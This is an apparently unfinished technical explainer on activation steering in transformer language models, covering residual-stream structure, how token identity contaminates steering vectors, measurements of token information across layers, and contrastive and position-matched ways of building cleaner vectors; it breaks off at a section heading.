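# Isolating Steering Directions in Transformer Residual-Stream Activations

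## Hidden states, token vectors and steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. A language model turns text into vectors, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises them layer by layer before using them to score every candidate for the next word. Adding another vector partway through changes those scores. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's vectors for the prompt "Hate" from its vectors for the prompt "Love", and added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

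Adding a steering vector rarely changes only one thing. A model's hidden states also encode the current input token and the token the model is about to output, and a vector computed from examples can easily pick up some of this information along with the target behaviour. Isolating a steering direction means finding one that changes the target behaviour and carries little other information.

### From a token to a prediction

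Almost all current text-generating models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains their computation step by step. Following one token through these steps helps in understanding them.

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up one row of the embedding matrix $W_E$. That row is the token's embedding, and it is the same whatever the surrounding text. The embedding of "is" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector to which every layer adds its output. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. In GPT-2-XL, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

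Every layer then makes two additions to the hidden state at each position. The attention block computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of the hidden states at those positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result. This is how information about "France" gets to the position of "is". The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. Both blocks first normalise their input. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only rescales.

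After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. "Paris" gets a high probability if the final hidden state points in much the same direction as the row for "Paris".

So the hidden state at this position starts as a vector for "is" and must end as a vector from which "Paris" can be read. According to Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and a fixed matrix reads the prediction directly from it at the last layer. "Token identity" covers both the token at the position and the token the model is about to predict there.

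The embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ do different jobs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), which introduced the residual-stream view, considers a transformer with no layers. Its scores are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If $W_U$ inverted $W_E$, this model would predict "Barack" after "Barack". Removing embedding directions from a hidden state may therefore leave the unembedding directions in place, and vice versa.

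The unembedding also gives a cheap way to look at the layers in between. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state $h$ as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. The list usually makes sense in late layers but often doesn't in early ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which nothing is interpretable before layer 21, and attributes this to the lens's assumption that hidden states use the same coordinates at every layer. A nonsensical list at layer 10 is therefore weak evidence about what that layer contains, because the information may be there in a form that $W_U$ does not decode correctly.

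### A sum that subtraction cannot undo

Since every block adds its output, the hidden state after layer $L$ is a sum. Writing $e$ for the embedding,

$$h^{(L)} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

Elhage and colleagues call this structure deeply linear. They conclude that information added by one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, as some attention heads and neurons appear to do. They also conclude that individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and every matrix to match would give the same model. Work on steering therefore looks for directions, which may run across all the coordinates at once.

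Subtracting $e$ from $h$ does not fully remove the current token's influence, because every other term in the formula also depends on $e$. Suppose a model has one layer, which computes a function $f$ of the stream. Then $h = e + f(e)$, and subtracting $e$ leaves $f(e)$, which still differs from token to token. The output of $f$ also can't be split into a part that comes from the token and a part that comes from the context, because $f$ is nonlinear. For example, if $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the token contributes $-2$ and the context contributes $3$, then $f(-2+3) = 1$, while $f(-2) + f(3) = 3$.

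The same fact affects steering. John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ at one layer does not simply add $v$, or a simple function of $v$, to the state at a later layer, because every block after the edit receives a different input and computes a different output. Hewitt grants that high-level behaviours often respond to added vectors, and suspects that training makes additive structure easy to learn. But the architecture guarantees none of this, so steering vectors and the logit lens both have to be justified by their results.

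The disagreement with Elhage and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. The sum still lets us split the final scores by block. Ferrando and colleagues show that if the final normalisation is treated as a constant, each block's output times $W_U$ is that block's direct contribution to the score of each token. We can therefore compute exactly how much the embedding of "is" adds directly to the score for "Paris". This calculation leaves out what the embedding adds indirectly, through the forty-odd layers in between, and most of the interesting behaviour depends on those indirect effects.

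### The steering edit

A steering vector $v$ is a vector that someone adds to hidden states in order to make a behaviour more or less likely:

$$h' = h + a v$$

Here $a$ is the steering coefficient, and a negative $a$ reverses the direction of steering. The remaining layers compute with $h'$ in place of $h$. The same $v$ can be used in any number of contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the later computation, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

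The most common way to compute $v$ is a difference in means, which is the average hidden state on examples with the behaviour minus the average on examples without it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used two-choice questions. They ran each question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the other letter, took the hidden state at the letter, and averaged the differences. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding the vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

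Anyone applying the edit has three choices to make.

**Layer.** Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Turner and colleagues also recommend middle layers, although in their sweep of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6. Steering at that layer produced wedding words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

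**Position.** Turner and colleagues add their vectors at a few positions in the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers both steering all tokens and steering only those the model generates.

**Coefficient.** Turner and colleagues typically use coefficients below 15. Panickssery and colleagues capped theirs because larger ones made the text worse, according to both human readers and the model they used as a grader. A coefficient is hard to transfer between layers because the norm of the hidden state grows with depth. In GPT-2-XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, or nearly threefold over 24 layers. A vector added with the same coefficient at layer 30 is therefore about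 a third as large, relative to the hidden state, as it is at layer 6. Even at one layer, using a single coefficient for all inputs often gives poor results, according to several studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026).

### Norm, cosine and projection

Three measures are common in this field, and vectors of two numbers are enough to explain them. Suppose the first number records which token is at a position, and the second records how strongly the model tends to refuse a request. Real hidden states have no such labels, which is why steering directions are difficult to isolate. Let the hidden state be $h = (12, 5)$ and the steering vector be $v = (3, 4)$.

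A vector's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of $h$ is $\sqrt{144 + 25} = 13$, and the norm of $v$ is 5.

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and $-1$ for opposite directions. For $h$ and $v$ it is $(36 + 20)/(13 \times 5) \approx 0.86$. The cosine between $v$ and the refusal axis is $0.8$, and between $v$ and the token axis $0.6$. The squares of these two cosines are 0.64 and 0.36, so 36% of the squared length of this "refusal" vector lies along the token axis.

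The projection of $h$ on $v$, which is $56/5 = 11.2$, measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$. Projection can also remove a direction from a vector. The part of $v$ along the token axis is $(3, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 4)$. Steering with the original vector at $a = 2$ moves $h$ from $(12, 5)$ to $(18, 13)$, which raises the refusal component but also changes the token component. Steering with the cleaned vector gives $(12, 13)$, which raises refusal by the same amount and leaves the token component unchanged.

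Both cosine and projection have practical uses in steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* includes a method that computes each hidden state's projection on the steering direction and raises it to a target value only if it falls short. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used cosines to study why steering fails, testing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. The averaged vector worked more reliably when the differences from individual question pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun interprets this to mean that steering is unreliable for behaviours that no single direction approximates well. He also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt, and these performed about equally well despite pointing in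 clearly different directions. Performance alone cannot show whether each vector contains material that is specific to its prompts and has little to do with the behaviour, or whether several directions produce the behaviour.

### Three claims about token identity

In *Representation Preference Optimization*, the notes to a 2024 software project marked as work in progress, Michael J. Clark (writing as wassname) argued that hidden states are "dominated by the embedding and unembedding information" and that the target should be "internal steering information". He gave this as his reason for transforming hidden states before comparing them, but reported no measurement to support it. Clark gives a broader explanation in *AntiPaSTO* (2026), where he attributes the noise in raw comparisons to positional artefacts, normalisation effects and unrelated differences of meaning, and no longer singles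 out the embedding and unembedding.

The 2024 sentence runs together three claims:

- Size: token identity takes up much of the hidden state.
- Contamination: token identity gets into steering vectors and causes part of what they do.
- Removal: some transformation takes token identity out and leaves the behaviour in.

The size claim is plausible at both ends of the network, for the reasons already given, but remains an open question in the middle, where most steering happens. It is also ambiguous, because size could mean share of squared length or share of dimensions. In the example above, the token number accounts for 144 of the 169 units of squared length, or 85%, but only one of the two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly in a small fraction of the dimensions, so token identity could account for most of a hidden state's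 length and still leave the other dimensions free for other information.

Contamination depends on whether the tokens differ systematically between the two groups of examples, not on how large the token number is. If the state with refusal is $(12, 9)$ and the state without it is $(12, 5)$, the token number is the larger of the two in both states, but the difference is a clean $(0, 4)$. If the states are $(1, 9)$ and $(-2, 5)$, the token number is small in both, but the difference is $(3, 4)$, the contaminated vector from before. The multiple-choice method could produce this contamination, because the hidden states that Panickssery and colleagues compared always separate by whether the letter is "A" or "B". They separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers (for refusal in the 7B model, visibly at layer 10 and not at layer 9). The letters should largely cancel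 in the average if the behaviour goes with "A" as often as with "B", but if it goes mostly with "A", the vector will partly be a vector for the letter "A".

Removing token identity could fail even if token identity is large and contaminates the vector. Removal was easy in the toy example because the token and refusal directions were at right angles, but they need not be in a trained model. A refusal usually opens with one of a few words, such as "Sorry" or "I", and raising the probability of those words may be part of how the model refuses. If so, a transformation that removes every direction tied to an output token would also remove part of the refusal direction.

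## Measuring how much of a hidden state is token identity

The size claim is the easiest of the three to test because it needs no steering. The test involves running a model on ordinary text, saving the hidden states and measuring how much of them depends on the token. The difficulty is that "how much" could mean the length of the vectors, the differences between them or their effect on the output.

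### Why both ends carry token identity

Near the input, hidden states retain token identity because the skip connection carries the residual stream around each block, so the embedding stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured how gradually the stream changes in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the hidden state at the last token of 1,000 text samples, before every attention block and every MLP, and correlated each coordinate with the same coordinate one step later. The correlations were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and rose from there. The stream can still change a lot over the whole network, since ten steps at 0.8 can reduce a correlation to about 0.1.

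Li and Subramani (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They trained simple classifiers to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") from a model's internal vectors. In the middle layers, the classifiers were right roughly 60–90% of the time when they read the residual stream, but 20–40% when they read only the output of the attention heads. So either the stream carries most of this information forward or the MLPs keep rewriting it, rather than attention supplying it afresh at each layer.

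At the output end, the cause is the training objective. Let $h$ be the last hidden state after normalisation, $u_v$ the row of $W_U$ for token $v$, $p_v$ the probability the model gives that token, and $y the$ token that actually comes next. The loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \sum_v p_v u_v - u_y$$

Training therefore moves $h$ towards the row of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The last hidden state affects the loss only through these scores, so the model must convert whatever it has computed about the text into differences between token scores.

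These two causes conflict, as Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, point out. The state at a position starts as the embedding of one token, and training pushes it towards the next one. They suspected that the leftover input token interferes with the prediction, so they trained 150-million-parameter models that shrink the stream as it passes a layer:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = \alpha h^{(\ell)} + F_\ell(\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)}))$$

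Here $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes. Setting $\alpha$ to zero made training worse. When the model could learn where to shrink the stream, its scores on four text benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. If the leftover token does interfere, it seems to lower the model's performance only slightly.

### Why subtracting the embedding does not remove the token

In the one-layer example, $h = e + f(e)$, subtracting $e$ leaves $f(e)$ behind. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters in a trained model, Pythia-160M. It averages each token's hidden states at each layer, and finds the 16 directions that capture the most variance in a sample pooled across layers. These directions hold 79% of the variance in the middle of the network but only 12% at layer 0, where the states are embeddings. The low figure at layer 0 is partly a result of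 the pooling, which favours layers where states vary most. Even so, most of the variation between tokens in the middle of the network lies in directions in which the embeddings vary little, so subtracting an embedding there removes little of it.

Later layers also add information that depends on how the text uses the token. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separate this out by averaging the hidden states of word $i$ when it belongs to grammatical class $c$, and splitting the average into four parts:

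$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

For "walk" used as a verb, $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes, $\alpha$ is what "walk" has in common as a noun and as a verb, and $\beta$ is what verbs have in common. The remainder, $\gamma$, is specific to "walk" as a verb. In all six pretrained transformers examined, $\gamma$ was present and grew with depth. Small networks with a nonlinearity, trained on an artificial language in which word and class effects add up, still developed a small but detectable $\gamma$ in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop one.

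So subtracting a fixed vector for each token doesn't remove everything a model has added about that token. Subtracting the token's average state at the layer being studied works better than subtracting its embedding because it also removes $\alpha$, but it leaves the part of $\gamma$ that varies with how the token is used.

### Comparing hidden states with single-token states

In *Tokenized SAEs*, a study of sparse autoencoders, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how closely a state in context resembles the state the model computes for the token alone. They gave the model a beginning-of-sequence marker followed by the token of interest and recorded the state at the second position in every layer, which they call the token's unigram state. They then ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens, took the state at the last position, and computed its cosine similarity with three unigram states: that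 of the prompt's last token, that of its first token, and the most similar one in the vocabulary.

The best match had a very high cosine similarity at all layers of all the models tested, and the last token's unigram state was often nearly as close. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens of the prompt were generally enough to compute a good approximation of the state throughout the network.

The comparison with the first token is a control. The first of 128 tokens should have little to do with the state at the last position, so its cosine shows roughly how similar any state is to any unigram state. Only the gap between the two curves tells us about token identity. The control is necessary because all the hidden states at a layer share a large common component, their mean, and a shared mean makes unrelated vectors look alike. Take the states $(10, 3, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 3)$, where the first number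 is the shared mean and the other two belong to different tokens. Their cosine is $100/109 \approx 0.92$, although the tokens have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean leaves $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$, whose cosine is 0. (The same shared mean can end up in steering vectors.)

A centred version of the comparison would be

$$\cos(h - m,\; s_t - m')$$

where $s_t$ is the unigram state of token $t$, $m$ is the mean over states in context and $m'$ is the mean over unigram states. The two means have to be separate, because a state at the second position with no context differs systematically from one at position 128.

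Centring can also make the average cosine misleading. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that if $K$ centred vectors have equal norms, the average cosine between pairs of them is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, whatever their directions. The vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero, and the dot products between different vectors must cancel the squared norms. An average cosine near zero after centring is therefore not evidence that a model keeps its tokens apart, and Abrahao withdrew some earlier claims for this reason. The informative test is whether a state is closer to its own token than to other tokens.

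Dooms and Wilhelm also report that figure. If I had to choose one number, I would choose it over the cosines.

At every layer of every model, more than 20% of the time, the nearest unigram state was that of the prompt's last token or a variant differing only in spaces or capitals. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess would almost never be right. A shared mean raises all the cosines but has much less effect on which is highest.

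Unigram states are also a poor estimate of what a token contributes in context. In the discussion under a post also called *Tokenized SAEs*, the same researchers report a test on GPT-2 small with one learned vector per token, trained alongside a sparse autoencoder. The nearest learned vector identified the exact last token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10, compared with 77% and 35% for the unigram states. The current token is thus easy to recover near the end of this 12-layer model, although its component of the hidden state could still be small.

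According to the post, the resemblance holds only when measured by squared error. If the model continues from the state computed for the last few tokens, its predictions are much worse than with the real state. The difference between the two states has a small norm but matters for the output.

### From the current token to the next one

Lys and colleagues looked for the depth at which states stop resembling the input token and start resembling the output token. Gemma-2-2B suits this because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the logit lens can return either token. In a passage containing "musical chord into the intensities", the state at "chord" decodes to "chord" up to layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and "into" from layer 18 onwards.

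Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they counted how often the input token or the next token was among the five best matches. Early layers matched the input, late layers matched the next token, and layers in between mostly matched neither. They also computed where each state falls on the line between the two embeddings, which we can write as

$$p = \frac{(h - e_{\text{in}}) \cdot (e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\|e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\|^2}$$

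The value $p$ is 0 at the input token and 1 at the output token. In Gemma-2-2B, hidden states shift from the input token toward the output token around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B show a similar shift at somewhat different depths. Tokens in the same passage can shift at different layers. Because $p$ ignores everything off the line through the two tokens, a state with $p = 0.5$ may have almost all its length in directions unrelated to either token.

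Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a changeover at a similar depth by editing states instead of decoding them. They used 144 prompts of the form "Four months from May is" with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. To edit the input, they took the average state for another month, subtracted the average state for May, and added the difference at the position of "May". To edit the prediction, they took the average state on prompts where the model predicts, say, October, subtracted the average where it predicts September, and added the difference at the last position. The input edit worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the prediction edit worked in the last third.

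Late input edits probably fail because attention has already copied the month to the last position, so changing the original has no further effect. "May" could still be present at its own position.

Haim and McNamee also asked what feature of a late state encodes the predicted token. On Wikipedia text, they compared the distance between pairs of states with the difference between the resulting predictions. For states at different tokens, the angle between them tracked the difference in predictions, but only in the late layers. Straight-line distance did not track it reliably in any layer. Replacing a state's direction while keeping its norm changed the predicted month in late layers, whereas changing only the norm had no effect in any layer. This is partly because the final normalisation removes the norm of the last hidden state before the unembedding is applied.

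### The prediction direction and the axes of variance

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that the row of $W_U$ for the predicted token is almost at right angles to the directions along which hidden states vary most from prompt to prompt. Guda calls this row the prediction direction, and the directions of greatest variation are the principal axes. If late states encode the prediction by their direction, we might expect the prediction direction to be among the principal axes. Averaged over depth and over ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was 84° for short questions with one-token answers, 87° for story openings, and 86° for a mixture of languages, code and mathematics. At the final layer it fell to 73°, 82° and 81°.

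The near-right angles averaged over depth, which Guda takes as a sign that models keep the prediction separate from other variation, are close to what chance would give, or slightly smaller. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89° with any single axis. With the space spanned by twelve axes, the most that Guda puts in the leading group, the expected squared cosine is $12/4096$, which corresponds to about 87°. In the final layer, however, the prediction direction is clearly closer to the main axes than a random direction would be.

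The prediction direction is also only one of about a hundred thousand rows. Guda explains in a shorter account of the study that a token is predicted because it scores higher than the other tokens, which does not show that the model stores the predicted token along that token's row. In one experiment, Guda removed the prediction direction from the leading axes at about 70% of the network's depth, then scrambled those axes. The first generated token changed in 64% of prompts. Directions at right angles to the predicted token's row can evidently change which token is predicted, by altering the other tokens' scores or what later layers compute.

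### Length, variance and influence

"How much" of a hidden state is token identity can mean its share of the squared length, its share of the variance, or its influence on the output, and these can differ widely. In the toy state $(12, 5)$, the first number records the token and accounts for 85% of the squared length. If every prompt ends in the same token, the first number is 12 in every state and accounts for none of the variance. If the later layers use only the second number, the first has no influence on the output.

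Abrahao measured the share of variance for the next token. The method groups hidden states at layer $L-1$ by the token that comes next in the text, and splits the total variance into the spread within each group and the spread between groups. It splits the second part again, into differences between ten broad categories of token and differences between tokens in the same category. Some of the 14 models:

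| Model | Context (same next token) | Token within category | Category | Next token in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 15.3% |

Apart from GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case, the next token accounts for 9–21% of the variance. The result barely changes when the analysis covers about 25,000 tokens instead of 500. This share probably understates the role of prediction, because the method groups states by the token that came next, not the one the model predicted. If the model strongly predicts "Paris" and the text continues with "lovely", the state goes into the "lovely" group. Two states in the same group can also lead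 to very different probabilities for all the other tokens, and the method attributes that difference to context.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides the nearest equivalent measurement for the current token. It studies transformers that have to infer a hidden task from their context. Late in the context, the task and the current token together explain most of the variance in hidden states. This suggests that the current token accounts for a large share of the variance, but does not show how large, because the calculation does not separate the token from the task and ordinary text has no single hidden task.

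Neither the length nor the variance of a part of the state closely predicts its influence on the output. Guda disturbed different parts of the state once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and measured the change in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Scrambling the thousands of low-variance directions gave an average divergence of 2.8. Halving their length gave 0.047, about the same as scrambling the handful of highest-variance directions (0.052). The low-variance directions together affect the output far more than the highest-variance ones do, although each has little effect alone.

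Clark's word "dominated" is therefore accurate for the first layers, where the state is little more than the embedding. In the last layers it is accurate about influence, since the final state can affect the output only through token scores. If it refers to the identity of the next token, it is wrong about variance in those layers, because next-token identity explains at most about a fifth of the variance in all but one of Abrahao's models. Nobody has shown that the word is accurate for the middle layers in any of the three senses. The high cosines with unigram states are the closest evidence, but they include the mean shared by all tokens.

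### Which layers are least affected

The best layers for avoiding both the current and next tokens are those where the hidden state encodes the current token only weakly and does not yet encode the next. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to find where the current token is hardest to recover. At each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden state to the input embedding space and checked whether the nearest embedding belonged to the token at that position. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, then dropped again near the end. Li and Subramani used classifiers to identify dictionary forms and found that accuracy declined with depth, more gradually in large decoder models.

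Li and Subramani found that their classifiers did almost as well when each word form had a random label, and they conclude that the classifiers were mostly picking up surface form and not a deeper notion of the word. This is still a problem for steering, because a classifier can learn random labels only if the hidden state contains information that identifies the word form, and surface form is what we want to avoid.

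These results, together with the changeover to the next token at about two thirds of the depth, suggest steering at roughly 40–60% of the depth, or layers 13 to 19 of a 32-layer model. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is at the edge of this range. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, far below this range, so low token identity is not the only thing that makes a layer good for steering.

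Token identity still affects hidden states in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with mostly the same words but a different meaning. Hidden states often placed the original sentence closer to the one with the same words than to the paraphrase, most often in the middle layers, where the probes did worst. A linear probe may therefore fail to identify the token even though the token still affects distances between states, and a difference in means depends on those distances.

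The choice also depends on the model family. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, Li and Subramani found that a few directions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers. The cause appears to be a few coordinates with very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. Steering vectors for grammatical features such as tense worked less well in those layers, as measured by the researchers' own classifiers. With these families, it is worth trying layers on either side of the middle and checking for oversized coordinates before trusting any cosine similarity or share of variance.

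## Cancelling token identity by contrast and centring

A difference in means can remove token identity without anyone having to locate it. If the same tokens occur in both groups of examples, their contribution is in both averages and disappears on subtraction. The procedure is to write examples that show the behaviour and others that match them in everything else, run the model on all of them, and record the hidden state at one layer and one chosen position. The steering vector is then

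$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^-$$

where $h^+$ are the states with the behaviour and $h^-$ the states without it. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives the condition for this to work: everything other than the target must have a similar average in the two groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first two record the token at the position, with $(10, 0)$ for token A and $(0, 10)$ for token B. The third is $1$ when the behaviour is present and $-1$ when it is absent.

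| Positives ending in A | Negatives ending in A | Difference in means | Behaviour's share of squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $(10,0,1) - (10,0,-1) = (0,0,2)$ | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | $(10,0,1) - (0,10,-1) = (10,-10,2)$ | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | $(6,4,1) - (4,6,-1) = (2,-2,2)$ | 33% |

If $g$ is the gap between the two percentages, written as a fraction, the difference is $(10g, -10g, 2)$ and the behaviour's share is $1/(1+50g^2)$. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share from a third to two thirds.

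Leaving the balance to chance is risky with small samples. If each example ends in A or B at random, the gap is zero on average but rarely zero in any one dataset. With $n$ examples per group, the expected squared length of the leftover token part is $100/n$, compared with 4 for the behaviour, so the two are equal at 25 examples per group. Pairing each positive example with a negative one that ends in the same token makes the gap exactly zero for any number of pairs.

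The example assumes that a token adds the same numbers whether or not the behaviour is present. Houghton and colleagues found that real models also add a part specific to each combination of word and grammatical class, and something similar could happen with behaviours. If so, and every example ends in A, the difference would include any effect of the behaviour that is specific to A. Matching tokens within pairs and varying them between pairs is therefore better, because these specific parts then tend to average out.

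### Mismatches that are easy to miss

The groups can differ in more than their tokens. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing, any of which can end up in the vector just as a difference in tokens can.

Sometimes the model's own mistakes create the mismatch. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines steering vectors for logical inference, where a model labels a pair of statements, for example as "entailment" or "contradiction". A natural way to build a vector for good reasoning is to subtract the model's average state on failures from its average state on successes. But if the failures fall mostly on one label, the result is close to the difference between the two labels' averages. Adding the vector then pushes the model towards one answer, whether or not it improves the reasoning.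 A simple remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label before averaging.

When no matched examples are available, researchers can look for matches among the hidden states. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) collects the states at every token of a positive and a negative set of prompts and responses, pairs each positive state with the negative state in the same batch that has the highest cosine similarity to it, and subtracts one from the other. The reasoning is that a state contains both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar state should leave the difference in context.

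Pairing each positive state with its nearest negative state should often match tokens, because states closely resemble those computed for their last token alone. But the search does not require the tokens to match. It is also biased, since the nearest negative state may be near partly because it already contains some of the behaviour. Subtracting it would then remove some of what we want to keep. Counting the pairs that share a token would be an easy way to check how often the tokens match.

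### Which position to read

Even when the tokens match perfectly, the choice of position can determine whether the vector works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) computed vectors for 512 concepts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used 400 prompts asking for thoughts on a statement such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage".

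Every prompt ended with the same four chat-formatting tokens: a header-opening marker, the word "assistant", a header-closing marker, and a line break. The effect of the current token therefore cancels at each of these positions. The main extraction method was a Recursive Feature Machine, which trains a predictor and finds the direction it is most sensitive to. With this method, vectors for moods scored about 73% when read at the opening marker and 99% at the closing marker, while vectors for fears scored about 75% at the opening marker and 10% at the closing marker.

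The same happens with a plain difference in means:

| Concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.5% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 75.6% |
| Love of a place | 72.3% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 24.2% | 77.3% |
| Personas | 39.0% | 12.4% | 48.9% | 27.4% | 60.2% |
| Experts | 9.2% | 14.1% | 43.1% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Moods | 53.9% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
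| Average | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |

A fear vector read at the closing marker would have failed to steer the model because of where it was read, but the failure would have looked like evidence that fears cannot be steered.

The last column uses a rule that picks a position separately for each layer. For each position $t$, the rule adds up the attention weights $A_{t,j}$ from $t$ to every token $j of the instruction$ and takes the highest total over the prompts. It then chooses the $t$ with the largest value. The idea is that a position can carry the concept only if attention has brought it there from the instruction.

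Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the position where the two groups' states differed most. That worked less well, and they suspect that some of the difference came from things unrelated to the concept, such as token positions. The prompts with an instruction are longer, so their final tokens sit at later positions.

These scores measure whether a concept can be steered at all. GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept, and only the best result across several steering coefficients counted for each question. A vector could score 100% and still have large off-target effects.

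The predicted token needs matching too. The formatting fixes the next token for every prompt at the first three positions, but at the line break the next token is the first word of the reply, which the instruction can easily change. A vector read there in a late layer could contain the difference between two opening words. Reading one of the earlier formatting tokens avoids this, and according to the table, results at the opening or closing marker are little or no worse on average.

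### Subtracting a general average

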